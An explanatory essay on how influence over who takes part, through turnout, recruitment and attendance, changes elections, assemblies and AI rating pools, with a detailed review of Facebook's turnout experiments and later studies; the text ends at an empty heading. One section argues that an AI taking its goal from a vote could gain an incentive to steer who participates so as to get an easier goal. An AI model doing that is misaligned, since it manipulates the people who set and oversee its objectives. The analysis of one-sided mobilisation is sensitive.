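# How influence over who takes part can change collective decisions, and what it means for AI that learns from them

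## How can a vote change when nobody changes their mind?

A collective decision is a choice that a group of people make together under an agreed procedure. Examples include elections, referendums, votes in a legislature, the recommendations of a citizens' assembly (a group of ordinary people, chosen largely by lot, who hear evidence on a question and then vote on it) and the ratings that a pool of hired people give to a chatbot's answers. The deciding body is the people whose votes or deliberation settle the question. It rarely includes everyone who had the right to take part, because some people stay at home, decline an invitation or drop out halfway. The result depends on the deciding body's composition, meaning the mix of groups and opinions in it, as well as on what each member thinks.

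Anyone who wants a different result can therefore try to change people's opinions or change who takes part. Persuasion changes what a participant prefers. Mobilisation gets people to take part who otherwise would not, and demobilisation does the reverse; neither changes preferences. In a campaign, these effects are harder to separate because, as Hill, Hopkins and Huber (2021) point out in *Not by turnout alone*, the reasons that lead some voters to switch sides may lead others to turn out or abstain. They study change between two elections, using two related terms, conversion and composition. Conversion is the change that comes from people who vote both times but choose differently the second time. Composition, in this sense, is the change that arises when the voters who drop out and the voters who come in favour different parties.

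Campaign strategists argue about this distinction. In April 2026 the Republican pollster Patrick Ruffini claimed that his party could hold its ground in that year's midterm elections by getting more of its own supporters to vote. Morris (2026), in *No, higher turnout won't fix the Republicans' midterms problem*, used turnout records to argue that most of the Democrats' gains since 2024 came from people who had switched, and only a minority from changes in who voted. Which of them a party believes determines whether it spends its money on reminding and alarming its supporters or reconsiders what it offers voters.

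### The arithmetic

Suppose that the people entitled to vote fall into groups, by age, district, party or anything else. A group's contribution to side A is its size, times the share of its members who turn out, times the share of those voters who support A. Add this up over all the groups, divide by the total number of votes, and the result is A's share:

A's share of the vote = Σ (size × turnout × support for A) ÷ Σ (size × turnout)

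The sign Σ stands for the sum over all groups. Axelrod (1972) used the same idea in *Where the Votes Come From*, splitting each group's contribution to a party into size, turnout and loyalty to study the American party coalitions of 1952 to 1968. Turnout enters the formula separately from support, so a change in turnout can change the share even if every opinion stays the same. People easily forget this. In *Measuring the Contribution of Voting Blocs to Election Outcomes*, Grimmer, Marble and Tanigawa-Lau criticise the common practice of crediting groups with a victory based on how strongly they favoured the winner, without considering how many people are in each group and how many of them vote.

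In this example, 480,000 of the 1,000,000 people entitled to vote favour A, 520,000 favour B, and nobody changes their mind. The two groups are A's supporters and B's supporters, so support for A is 1 in the first group and 0 in the second.

| Turnout among A's supporters | Turnout among B's supporters | Votes for A | Votes for B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 240,000 | 260,000 | 48.0% |
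| 60% | 60% | 288,000 | 312,000 | 48.0% |
| 55% | 50% | 264,000 | 260,000 | 50.4% |
| 50% | 46% | 240,000 | 239,200 | 50.1% |

With turnout at 50% on both sides, B wins by 260,000 to 240,000. Raising turnout to 60% on both sides brings in 100,000 more people but leaves A's share unchanged. If turnout rises to 55% among A's supporters only, A wins by 264,000 to 260,000. A also wins, by 240,000 to 239,200, if turnout stays at 50% among A's supporters but falls to 46% among B's. Changing participation more on one side than on the other, by design or by accident, is usually called differential mobilisation. The last case does this by lowering turnout on one side instead of raising it on the other.

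A large change in turnout therefore does not show by itself that the result has changed. About a million New Jersey citizens who voted in the 2024 presidential election did not vote in the 2025 state election. According to an analysis from Michigan State University, such a drop would not be a composition problem if the partisan make-up of the voters had stayed the same. But it changed, because people registered with neither major party stayed home in the largest numbers.

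What decides the example is the ratio between the two turnout rates. A wins once turnout among its supporters exceeds turnout among B's by a factor of 520,000 ÷ 480,000, or about 1.083. That means 54.2% against 50%, or 50% against 46.1%. The closer opinion is to an even split, the smaller the factor. At 49 to 51 it is about 1.04, while at 40 to 60 it is 1.5, and A would need more than 75% turnout against B's 50%. Differences toward the lower end of that range occur without anyone contriving them. According to the Pew Research Center, 89% of the people who voted for Donald Trump in 2020 voted again in 2024, against 85% of those who had voted for Joe Biden. That is a factor of 1.047. In a two-way contest where every opinion stayed put, it would be enough to overturn a deficit of 48.9 to 51.1, though not the 48 to 52 of the example. (This is only a way of gauging the size of the gap. Many people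 did change their vote between those elections, and many voted in just one.)

Persuading one voter to switch sides changes the margin more than turning out one extra supporter. As Hill and colleagues explain, a switch takes a vote from one side and adds it to the other, which moves the margin by two, while an extra supporter moves it by one. With B ahead by 20,000, A needs 10,001 converts or 20,001 extra supporters to win. But in the first row of the table, 240,000 of A's supporters stay home, and A needs only about one in twelve of them to vote. They already agree with A. Whether that makes it easier to get them to vote than to convert B's voters is an empirical question.

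Outsiders can also observe participation more easily than opinions. The secret ballot hides how a person voted, but American election officials keep lists of who voted, and Hill and colleagues used 37 million such records in their study. Someone who wants to change participation can look up who tends not to vote, but they have to guess people's opinions from party registration or other clues.

The effect of acting on turnout depends a good deal on how well people can guess who supports whom. The worked example is too generous because it assumes they can pick out A's supporters without error. Grimmer and Hersh (2024), in *How Election Rules Affect Who Wins*, offer a hypothetical with less accurate targeting. A state with one million eligible voters has voted 51% to 49% for the Democrat. The Republican legislature then adds voting requirements that affect 4% of the electorate, a group that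 is 60% Democratic, and lower turnout in that group by 3 percentage points. The law keeps 720 Democrats and 480 Republicans from voting, for a net Republican gain of 240 votes. If half the state had voted, the Democrat's lead would have been 10,000.

When a fraction s of a group supports A, each extra voter from that group adds an average of s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1, net votes for A. For a group that is 60% in favour, this comes to 0.2, so closing B's lead of 20,000 would take more than 100,000 additional voters, five times as many as if they all supported A. The net effect of any effort to change participation is the size of the group it reaches, times the change in turnout, times 2s − 1. An actor with a weak message that reaches millions of people and guesses their opinions accurately may therefore shift more votes than one with a strong message that doesn't know the opinions of the people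 it reaches.

### Where participation can change

In an open election, influence over who takes part works through turnout, the share of eligible voters who vote. In a smaller, selected body such as an assembly, it works through recruitment and attendance. Recruitment covers the steps from the first invitation to the final list of members, and attendance is whether those members come and stay to the end. The formula still works for an assembly if its turnout term is the product of a group's rates of invitation, acceptance, selection and attendance. If organisers invite two equally large groups at the same rate, and 6% of one accept but only 4% of the other, the first will hold 60% of the places unless a quota corrects it.

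On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters in the state received phone calls that used an AI-generated clone of President Biden's voice. According to the FCC, the American communications regulator, the message encouraged them to "save your vote for the November election", implying that anyone who voted in the primary could not vote in November. Such a call could lower turnout without changing anyone's view of a candidate. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the calls, $6 million under a law against faking the caller's number. Cruder attempts have continued. On the day of the November 2026 midterms, some residents of Fulton County, Georgia, received texts falsely claiming that their polling places had moved, according to a CNN report relayed in UA.News' *Americans Are Receiving Fake Messages About Changes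 to Polling Places* (2026). The authorities did not disclose who sent the texts or how many people received them.

Turnout can also rise on one side without anyone lying. Zittrain (2014) imagined such a case in The New Republic's *Facebook Could Decide an Election Without Anyone Ever Finding Out*, written after Facebook had experimented with election-day reminders. In this scenario, the company's chief executive shows an honest voting reminder to everyone except the users likely to vote against his preferred candidate. The users left out would have the most cause to complain, but they might never learn that the reminder existed.

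The Irish Citizens' Assembly of 2016 to 2018 shows how recruitment can put a result in doubt even when nobody seems to have been trying to steer it. The assembly had 99 citizen members. RED C, a market research firm, was supposed to recruit them by knocking on doors in randomly chosen areas, with quotas for sex, age and social class. In the winter of 2017–18, one recruiter instead found seven replacement members by telephone, through friends and family. All seven voted at the weekend of 13 and 14 January 2018, when the assembly considered how the country should hold referendums. A random check later revealed how they had been recruited. The Citizens' Assembly (2018) removed the seven and acknowledged that it could no longer determine the majority view on four of the questions. Two of those proposals had passed with 52% and 51%, which in a body of at most 99 people is no more than about two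 votes above half, while seven votes were in doubt. The assembly's statement gives no sign that the recruiter cared how the seven would vote.

The same assembly shows why attendance should be considered separately. It replaced 53 members over its life. According to the Citizens' Assembly's *Selection of members*, 20 of them had agreed to take part but never came to a meeting. Most of those who withdrew did so for personal reasons, such as illness or a change of job.

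Absences like these are innocent, but other people can take advantage of them. Republican leaders in North Carolina's House of Representatives spent months in 2019 trying to persuade enough Democrats to help them override the governor's veto of the state budget. On the morning of 11 September, they held the vote while most Democrats were away from their seats, as the Associated Press reported in *In unexpected vote, NC House agrees to override budget veto* (2019). An override needed three-fifths of the members present, according to Pulse Ghana's *North Carolina Republicans waited until colleagues were absent during a 9/11 memorial*. The override passed by 55 to 15, with 70 of the 120 members voting, according to the North Carolina General Assembly's *House Roll Call Vote Transcript for September 11, 2019* (2019), though early press reports gave the vote as 55 to 9.

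By mid-afternoon 115 members were voting, 60 Republicans and 55 Democrats. That vote was on a different motion, to recall the bill from the Senate, so the two tallies are not directly comparable. But with 115 members voting, an override would have needed three-fifths, or 69 votes, more than the Republicans present could supply on their own. Democrats said they had understood that the morning session would hold no recorded votes. The Associated Press reported the same day that Republican leaders denied having announced this. The Senate had yet to vote on the override, but it had passed the House because many Democrats were absent, after months of persuasion had failed.

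### When an AI takes its goal from the vote

An AI system takes its goal from a collective decision when its designers let a deciding body set that goal. For example, a city might hold a referendum on whether its street-management system should give priority to cars or buses, and the system would then pursue whichever option wins. Or a developer might ask a panel of citizens how a chatbot should handle a contested subject, and train the chatbot to follow the majority. Developers already do a more modest version of this routinely when they train chatbots partly on the ratings of hired people, whose preferences shape what the chatbot does. The learning process is the rule that turns observations such as these votes and ratings into a goal. A good argument for this arrangement is that a handful of engineers should not settle contested questions for everybody else. But the system learns the view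 of those who took part. In the example of the million voters, the same opinions would give the system A's programme under one set of turnout rates and B's under another.

This would be an ordinary sampling problem if the system only waited for the count, but it is more serious if the system can also reach the participants. *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (Bayar, 2026) describes the growing use of chatbots by campaigns. Bayar worries that the chatbots will give out false information or make promises the campaign does not stand behind. Software that can hold such a conversation can also remind one person to vote and not another, or make joining a panel sound like a pleasure or a chore. These campaign chatbots do not take their goals from the votes they might affect. A system that did would be able to influence the group that sets its goal, and its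 learning process might then be riggable, meaning that the goal it can expect to end up with depends on what it does. If one of the possible goals were easier for it to achieve than the other, it might have an incentive to influence who takes part. It could do this without tampering with ballots or changing anyone's opinion, and every vote in the final count would be the sincere choice of a person entitled to cast it.

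## How much can a platform's message change turnout?

Facebook ran the largest experiments on whether a message alone can change who votes. It showed an election-day reminder to almost all of its adult American users in 2010, and again in 2012. Such a reminder is about as mild as influence over participation can be, because it names no candidate, makes no argument, and takes up a few lines on a page people opened for other reasons. But it can reach tens of millions of people in a day at almost no cost to the company.

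### The experiment of 2010

On 2 November 2010, the day of the US congressional elections, every user in the country aged 18 or over who opened Facebook became part of an experiment. Bond, Fariss and colleagues, who describe it in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (2012), randomly assigned these users to three groups. The largest group, with 60,055,176 people, saw a message at the top of the News Feed, Facebook's stream of friends' posts. The message encouraged them to vote and included a link for finding their polling place, an "I Voted" button, a count of the users who had pressed it, and up to six small pictures of friends who had done so. Another 611,044 people saw the same message without the friends' pictures. The remaining 613,096 were the holdout group, who saw no message so that the researchers could compare the other groups' turnout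 with theirs.

Users could press the button without having voted, so the researchers also matched about 6.3 million of them to public voting records. Turnout among people who saw the faces was 0.39 percentage points higher than in the holdout group, with a standard error of 0.17. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary by chance across repeats of the experiment. The usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 0.06 to 0.72 points. Bond and colleagues report that earlier experiments with other ways of contacting voters had found effects of between 1 and 10 points, where they found any.

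The message without faces had no measurable effect: turnout among the people who saw it was identical to turnout in the holdout group. But the standard error of that comparison was 0.28 points, so the data would also fit an effect of half a point in either direction. Comparing the two messages directly gives better evidence that the faces mattered. The difference was again 0.39 points, with a standard error of 0.17. The faces also raised the share of people who pressed the button from 17.96% to 20.04%. That gain was more than five times as large as the gain in voting, so judging the reminder by its clicks would have greatly overestimated its effect on turnout.

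The researchers also tested whether the message affected the friends of the people who saw it. They ranked friendships by how much the two people interacted on the site, and defined close friends as those in the top fifth. The average user had about ten close friends, out of 149 friends in all. The researchers compared the turnout of people whose friend had seen the faces with the turnout of people whose friend was in the holdout group. For each close friend who saw the message, a user was 0.224 percentage points more likely to vote, while messages shown to other friends had no detectable effect on the user's turnout.

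Ordinary standard errors do not work here because the same person appears as the friend of many others. The researchers therefore kept the network and the votes fixed, randomly reshuffled the record of who saw which message, and recalculated the effect many times. Any effect in these reshuffled versions could only be due to chance, and 95% of them gave an effect between −0.181 and +0.174 points. The observed effect of 0.224 points is slightly above that range.

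Bond and colleagues derive their headline figure of 340,000 additional votes from these two numbers. The direct part is easy to reconstruct using the method in *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017), which reported the 2012 experiment. About 98% of the matched users, or 6.2 million people, had seen the faces, and 0.39% of 6.2 million is about 24,000. The voting records came from 13 states with roughly 40% of the country's registered voters, so dividing by 0.40 gives a national figure of 60,000 votes.

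The researchers calculated the indirect part by multiplying the effect of each close friend by the number of close friends, which gave 1.8 points per user. Ten friends at 0.224 points each would give 2.2, so the calculation implies an average nearer eight. Scaled up to the country, this is about 280,000 votes. The direct and indirect parts together equal 0.14% of the voting-age population, which was then about 236 million.

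### The repeat of 2012

Facebook tested the reminder again on the day of the 2012 presidential election. Jones and colleagues had reason to expect a smaller effect, because more people vote in presidential elections anyway and campaigns already send many messages to those who might not. Election spending rose from about $4 billion in 2010 to $7 billion in 2012.

The researchers also wanted to separate two things that the first experiment had combined. In 2010, people who saw the message could also see stories in their News Feed about friends who had reported voting. In 2012, the researchers assigned the message at the top of the page (the "banner") and the stories about friends (the "feed") independently, in a 2 × 2 design. They planned for 96% of all users to get both, 2% only the banner, 1% only the feed and 1% neither.

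The researchers collected 69.3 million voting records from the same 13 states and matched 15,060,897 of them exactly, by name, state and date of birth, to Facebook users. Only 10,155,987 of the matched users logged in on election day. The others could not have seen a banner, but dropping them from the analysis could have biased the comparison. Facebook had also sent an election-day notification to the phones of some users with its mobile app, and only to people assigned to the banner. The notification brought some of them to Facebook who would not otherwise have logged in that day.

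This spoils the comparison. Among the people who logged in, the banner group now included occasional users drawn in by the notification, while similar people in the group without the banner had not logged in and so were left out of the analysis. If occasional users vote at a different rate from regular ones, the two groups would differ in turnout even if the banner had no effect. Jones and colleagues found a sign of this problem, a statistically significant difference in age between the groups. They could not correct for it because they could not tell who had been eligible for the notification. They instead analyzed the full 15 million people, whom Facebook had assigned at random whether or not they logged in. This diluted the estimate, because a third of those people were not on Facebook that day.

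Turnout was 74.08% among the 14,458,236 people assigned to both treatments and 73.91% among the 150,139 assigned to neither. The raw difference was 0.17 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.40, so it could be due to chance. The researchers then adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010. This is a legitimate way to make the estimate more precise, because past voting predicts present voting and the treatment cannot have altered it. The adjusted effect was 0.24 points, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.44.

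The adjustment narrowed the interval only a little. The adjusted interval excludes zero mainly because the estimate rose from 0.17 to 0.24, which would happen if the small holdout group contained, by chance, slightly too many habitual voters. The adjustment is meant to correct such chance imbalances, and the adjusted figure is probably the better one. But the result is fragile because it depends on a correction of 0.07 points.

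Neither the banner nor the feed had a clear effect by itself. The estimates were 0.12 and 0.10 points, and both intervals included zero. Dividing the combined effect by the share of people who logged in gives about 0.35 points for those who were on Facebook that day, close to the 0.39 of 2010. (This assumes that the phone notification did nothing for people who read it and didn't open Facebook.)

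The banner again seemed to raise turnout among close friends, this time by 0.10 points for each close friend assigned to see it. Jones and colleagues defined close friends more strictly, as the top tenth of the friends with whom a person interacted, which left about five per person. Using the same scaling as before, they estimated 90,000 direct and 180,000 indirect votes, or 270,000 in total.

### Testing the claims

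The imprecision in both experiments comes almost entirely from the small holdout groups. In 2012, 14 million people received both treatments and only 150,000 received neither, and that smaller group accounted for nearly all the uncertainty. If Facebook had split the same people evenly, the margin of error would have been about 0.05 points instead of 0.22. According to Jones and colleagues, the uneven assignment was meant to keep the experience consistent for most users. The resulting intervals for direct votes run from about 9,000 to 110,000 in 2010, and from about 11,000 to 160,000 in 2012.

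The 2010 estimate may also be too high. With a standard error of 0.17, an estimate had to exceed 0.33 points to be statistically significant. If the true effect was 0.2 points, the experiment could reach significance only by overestimating it. The 2012 experiment partly addresses this concern, since it used different holdout users and also produced a positive estimate.

The totals also depend on how the researchers extrapolated from matched users. They matched only about 22% of the voting records in 2012 and counted the effect on everyone they could not match as zero. Matches fail for mundane reasons such as nicknames and typing errors, so the reminder may well have worked on unmatched people too, which would make the totals too low. However, dividing by 0.40 assumes that the states without usable records had as many matchable users and that those users responded in the same way.

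The evidence for the message's effect on users' friends is weaker than the evidence for its direct effect, although the effect on friends accounts for most of the estimated votes. In 2010, 98% of users saw the message with friends' faces, so nearly all of any user's close friends saw it too. Among people with ten close friends, fewer than one in ten would have had a close friend in the holdout group, and only about 0.4% would have had two or more. The experiment can therefore show roughly what happens when one close friend out of ten misses the message, but the figure of 280,000 votes depends on what would have happened if all ten had missed it. Bond and colleagues multiply the effect of one friend by the number of friends, which assumes that each friend who sees the message adds the same amount. The true total is larger than they report if each additional friend adds less, and smaller if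 several friends must see the message before anyone acts.

The definition of a close friend is also open to choice. Bond and colleagues describe their cut-off as arbitrary, and it coincides with the only two tenths of the ranking in which the effect on voting stood out from chance. The effect also seemed to grow with closeness in 2010, so the stricter definition used in 2012 should have produced a larger effect per friend, but the effect was less than half the size. Per user, the indirect effect fell from 1.8 points to 0.5. The presidential election and the inclusion of people who never logged in explain some of this. Chance may explain much of the rest, since centring the range from the 2010 reshuffling on the estimate gives very roughly 60,000 to 500,000 indirect votes. It is plausible that close friends mobilise each other to some extent, and two experiments point that way. It is much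 less certain that friends account for two-thirds of the total effect, as estimated in 2012, or four-fifths, as estimated in 2010.

Neither paper describes asking users for their consent, and doing so would have been difficult because the design enrolled everyone who opened the site. The ethics board of the University of California, San Diego approved the 2012 study. Although many people would see no harm in a reminder to vote, the researchers were influencing elections as well as studying them. By their own estimates, 340,000 people voted in 2010 and 270,000 in 2012 because of an experiment they did not know they were in. People in the holdout groups did not know that Facebook had withheld a reminder from them.

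Both messages were non-partisan and went to people chosen at random, so neither study shows a tilted result. Bond and colleagues point out that George W. Bush won Florida in 2000 by 537 votes. But if 52% of the 340,000 extra votes had favoured one party, its net gain would have been only 13,600 votes, spread across the entire country. The net gain would be much larger if a platform reminded only one side's supporters, as in Zittrain's scenario, but Facebook's experiments did not test that.

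### The 2020 studies

Later evidence comes from a collaboration between outside academics and Meta, Facebook's parent company, around the 2020 presidential election. Meta paid for the research, but the academics had the final say over the analysis and Meta could not block publication. The researchers tested broader changes than the earlier studies had, measuring what happens when people lose access to the whole platform, or see none of its political ads, for several weeks.

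For *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who normally spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. The researchers paid a randomly chosen 27% of them $150 to deactivate their accounts for the six weeks before the election. They paid the rest $25 to do so for one week, so that both groups went through the same procedure. Daily use in the six-week group fell by about 83% relative to the others.

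Turnout hardly changed. For both platforms, the 95% intervals exclude effects larger than about 1.6 points in either direction, and the estimates from official voting records were also close to zero. Online political activity, such as posting about politics and signing petitions, did fall.

This result is consistent with the earlier experiments, because an interval of ±1.6 points is wide enough to include an effect of 0.2 or 0.4. An experiment would need roughly half a million people in each of two equal groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.24 points in an electorate with 74% turnout. The deactivation study had a few thousand people in its smaller group.

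The sample in the Facebook deactivation study was limited partly because users had to consent. Meta showed invitations to 10.6 million users, of whom 673,388 clicked and 52,821 both consented and agreed to deactivate. Fewer than one in 500 of those invited were in the main sample. They were more liberal and more politically engaged than Facebook users in general, so the researchers weighted the sample to correct for this.

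Leaving Facebook also removes news, arguments and advertisements along with the reminder to vote, and it frees time for other things, so the effects of losing a helpful reminder and a harmful distraction could cancel out. The study also provides little evidence about friends, since nearly all of the participants' friends stayed on the platform.

Allcott and colleagues also estimated how leaving Facebook affected the balance between the parties. They scored each person +1 for a vote for Trump, −1 for a vote for Biden and 0 otherwise, and found that leaving Facebook lowered the average by 0.026. They explain that this could mean that 1.3% of Trump's voters switched to Biden, or that 2.6% of them stayed at home. The score cannot distinguish persuasion from a change in who voted. In separate estimates, turnout fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats, but neither change was statistically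 significant. The effect on the score also missed the threshold that the researchers had set in advance, after allowing for the number of outcomes they tested, so it is only weak evidence of an effect on the party balance.

*The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, March 2026), from the same collaboration, reports on an experiment with 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users. Meta replaced all political advertisements with other advertisements for a randomly chosen group during the six weeks before the 2020 election. For another group, on Facebook only, it removed just the advertisements that campaigns had aimed at them using lists of names or similar data. Participants had agreed that what they saw might change, but did not know that the study was about political advertising.

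The working-paper version of *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports no detectable effect on turnout, as measured by official voting records. Removing advertisements changed turnout by an estimated +0.8 points on Facebook (standard error 0.9, combining the two kinds of removal) and −0.2 points on Instagram (standard error 1.0). Neither estimate is distinguishable from zero, or from an effect of the size that Bond and colleagues reported.

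The published article says the results rule out effects on turnout greater than 0.0069 percentage points, which looks like a units error. The researchers coded turnout as 0 or 1, so 0.0069 would be 0.69 percentage points, about the upper end of the interval for self-reported turnout on Instagram. That bound limits only how much removing the advertisements could have raised turnout. The same interval allows a fall of about 1.7 points, so the study does not exclude the possibility that the advertisements had brought some people to the polls.

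The finding is even weaker evidence about reminders, because few of the advertisements were trying to get anyone to vote. Of the presidential ads that Facebook users saw, 46% were for fundraising, 26% for persuasion and 17% for collecting information about users. In a summary for the Cato Institute, the research team estimated that spending another $1,000 on advertising could have produced at most 8.7 additional voters, at about $115 each. Even at that rate, gaining the 90,000 direct votes estimated for 2012 would cost advertisers more than $10 million, whereas Facebook could put a banner at the top of its own page for free.

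### A fair estimate

The table compares the results. The 2020 rows show the effect of taking away the platform or its advertisements, so a negative number would mean that they had been raising turnout.

| Experiment | Comparison | Effect on turnout, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Message with friends' faces against no message | +0.39 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| 2010 | Message without faces against no message | 0.00 | −0.55 to 0.55 |
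| 2012 | Banner and feed against neither, raw | +0.17 | −0.05 to 0.40 |
| 2012 | The same, adjusted for past voting | +0.24 | 0.03 to 0.44 |
| 2020 | Six weeks without Facebook or Instagram against one week | close to 0 | within about ±1.6 |
| 2020 | No political advertisements on Facebook, voting records | +0.8 | −1.0 to 2.6 |
| 2020 | No political advertisements on Instagram, voting records | −0.2 | −2.2 to 1.8 |

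The two early experiments remain the best guide to the effect of a reminder that shows people which of their friends have voted. I averaged the 2010 result with the 2012 result for people who logged in, giving more weight to the more precise one. The direct effect comes to a little over a third of a percentage point, with an interval from about 0.1 to 0.6. This average combines a midterm with a presidential election and uses the adjusted figure for 2012; with the raw figure, it drops to about 0.3. A fair central estimate is three or four extra voters for every thousand people who see the message, though it could be as low as one. In a presidential election, two per thousand is more realistic across everyone a platform tries to reach, including people who never open it that day. Effects passed on through friends may add to this, perhaps doubling it or more, but the evidence does not support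 a firm multiplier.

The estimate is also old. Jones and colleagues warned that such effects could change as Facebook and people's use of it changed, and recommended repeating the experiment for that reason. The advertising study, though published in 2026, used data from 2020 and was too small to test whether the effect had persisted. People may now scroll past a reminder that was new to them in 2010, so the effect today could well be smaller than a third of a point. It could also be larger for a message that people receive more than once or one written for the individual reader, but Facebook's two experiments tested neither.

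## Can mobilising one side decide a result?

A reminder that brings out three or four extra voters per thousand gives neither side much advantage if everyone receives it and both sides respond alike. In Zittrain's scenario in The New Republic, the platform reminds only one side, which it identifies partly from what users have "liked" on the site. He called this digital gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour one party. He used the term for any service that arranges what people see to suit its own political agenda, so it also covers slanted news feeds and search results, which work mainly by persuasion, whereas the selective reminder affects only turnout. Zittrain pointed out that social networks had already reserved the right in their published policies to shape feeds as they liked, so the company might not have to tell its users.

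### How many people would it take?

The formula for groups in the first section also works for individuals. If p is the chance that a person backs the favoured side, then on average

net votes per person contacted = effect on turnout × (2p − 1)

If 80% of the people reminded support one side (p = 0.8) and the reminder raises turnout by 0.39 percentage points, as Facebook's did in 2010, that side gains 0.0039 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.00234 net votes per person reminded, or a little over two per thousand.

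Closing the 537-vote margin in Florida in 2000 would therefore have taken about 230,000 contacts, fewer than one for every twenty votes cast in the state. Closing a margin of 50,000 would take about 21 million contacts, more than the number of supporters either party has in any state. These figures depend on the Facebook experiments' uncertain estimate of the effect. If the true effect is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points, closing the Florida margin would have taken between 150,000 and 900,000 contacts.

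The effect on friends could greatly reduce these numbers, but only if enough of those friends back the favoured side. By the 2010 estimate, each person who saw the reminder added about 1.8 points of turnout in total across their close friends. The platform did not choose these friends, so some may back the other side. If q is the chance that a friend who votes as a result backs the favoured side, this effect adds 0.018 × (2q − 1) net votes per contact. The table assumes p = 0.8 throughout and also shows the weaker estimates from 2012, when the direct effect was 0.24 points and the effect through friends about 0.5.

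| Estimate | Friends who back the favoured side | Net votes per 1,000 contacts | Contacts to close 537 votes | Contacts to close 50,000 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, direct effect only | – | 2.3 | 230,000 | 21 million |
| 2010, with friends | 80% | 13.1 | 41,000 | 3.8 million |
| 2010, with friends | 65% | 7.7 | 69,000 | 6.5 million |
| 2012, direct effect only | – | 1.4 | 370,000 | 35 million |
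| 2012, with friends | 80% | 4.4 | 120,000 | 11 million |

The 80% rows assume that friends are as likely to back the favoured side as the people the platform targeted. That is generous because, although friends tend to agree about politics, the platform chose its targets for their opinions and did not choose their friends. If the friends divide evenly, the spillover adds votes without helping either side, and the figures for the direct effect alone apply. With the 2010 estimates, the reminder would help the other side on balance if fewer than about 44% of the friends it mobilised were on the favoured side.

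The number of people a platform can remind also limits the lead it can create. Suppose that opinion is evenly divided, and that the platform reminds everyone in the half of the electorate that seems to lean its way and is right about 80% of them. The direct effect is then 0.117 net votes for every hundred people entitled to vote, or a lead of about 0.18% of the votes cast if turnout is 65%. That would not have overturned Trump's 2016 wins in Michigan, Pennsylvania or Wisconsin, where his margins were 0.27%, 0.72% and 0.77%, according to Kim, Dahlke and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*. Including spillover to friends, assuming they agree 80% of the time, raises the limit to about 1%, which is larger than all three margins. So whether a one-sided reminder could decide anything beyond a near-tie depends mostly on the size of the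 spillover, which is the least certain number in the Facebook studies.

It also depends on how well the platform can guess which side people are on. Enos and Fowler, in *The Effects of Large-Scale Campaigns on Voter Turnout*, predicted Americans' party registration from race, gender and income alone, scoring Republicans as 0, Democrats as 1 and everyone else as 0.5. Predictions for different groups ranged from 0.09 to 0.84, but the average was 0.51 with a standard deviation of 0.13, so most people were near the middle. Reminding people with a score of 0.64, one standard deviation above the average, would take about twice as many contacts as at p = 0.8. A platform that knows what its users read, like and say about themselves should predict much more accurately.

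### What a real campaign achieved

The scenario assumes that a message can raise turnout on one side and not on the other. Acronym, a left-leaning non-profit organisation, ran a large test of something similar during the 2020 presidential election, when it spent US$8.9 million on online advertising against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden. In *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues (2023) measured the whole programme's effect on turnout. In February 2020, Acronym randomly selected about 2.5 million of the 31 million registered voters in Arizona, Michigan, North Carolina, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and withheld its advertisements from them until the election.

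Acronym aimed the advertisements at voters who scored between 30 and 70 out of 100 on a "Trump support score" from commercial models and were neither certain to vote nor certain to stay home. It favoured people who followed politics less closely or were less likely to have a degree. The researchers compared 1,711,547 people in the treatment group with 287,735 in the holdout group. They had to leave out everyone over 55 because Acronym had lost part of its records of whom it had targeted.

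Facebook could match only about 60% of the treatment group to accounts. Those people received an average of 754 advertisement impressions over eight months, or about three a day. This was much more exposure than a banner shown on one day, but turnout did not measurably change. The average effect was −0.06 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.12.

The average combines slightly different effects on the two sides. The programme raised turnout by 0.4 points (standard error 0.2) among Biden leaners (scores from 30 to 40) and lowered it by 0.3 points (standard error 0.3) among Trump leaners (scores from 60 to 70). The gap of 0.7 points was statistically significant (P = 0.036), but its 95% interval runs from about zero to 1.4.

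There are reasons to be cautious about this result. The researchers had planned to compare people by registered party, but that information was missing for 72% of them. They switched to the support score after seeing data on early voting, but before seeing final turnout. This was also one of several comparisons, and those by age, race, gender and the closeness of the state found no significant differences. The gap was larger in early voting, at 1.0 point in Biden's favour, while votes cast in person went 0.3 points the other way. Some of the people who voted early may just have voted sooner than they would have otherwise.

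The advertisements were also meant to persuade. They criticised Trump, praised Biden and promoted news articles, and Acronym did not show its separate get-out-the-vote material to these people. A Trump leaner who stayed home might have kept the same opinion of him but lost some enthusiasm, or might have come to think too little of him to vote for him without being won over to Biden. Aggarwal and colleagues had no data on how people voted, and they say they cannot tell which happened. The result is evidence that a one-sided message can push turnout in opposite directions, but it doesn't show that this can happen without changing anyone's opinion.

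Whatever the cause, votes gained this way were expensive. The programme targeted about 3.3 million people, and roughly a quarter of those in the study fell into each of the two leaning groups. Suppose that every extra Biden leaner voted for Biden, that every missing Trump leaner would have voted for Trump, and that nothing changed in between. The net gain would then be about 6,000 votes across five states, at about $1,500 each. If the support scores are read as percentages, around a third of the Biden leaners would really have voted for Trump, and so on in reverse. The gain then falls below 2,000, at nearly $5,000 each. (Neither figure counts people whom the advertisements persuaded to switch.)

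According to the supplement to *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, Acronym also ran a turnout programme from August 2020, aimed at left-leaning people who seldom voted, with its own randomly chosen holdout group. It could have measured the effect of mobilisation alone, which would have been close to a test of Zittrain's scenario. But it had about half the budget and half the participants of the persuasion programme, and the complete list of people in the treatment group was lost when employees left Acronym. The researchers judged what remained too small to provide good evidence.

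### Do rival campaigns cancel out?

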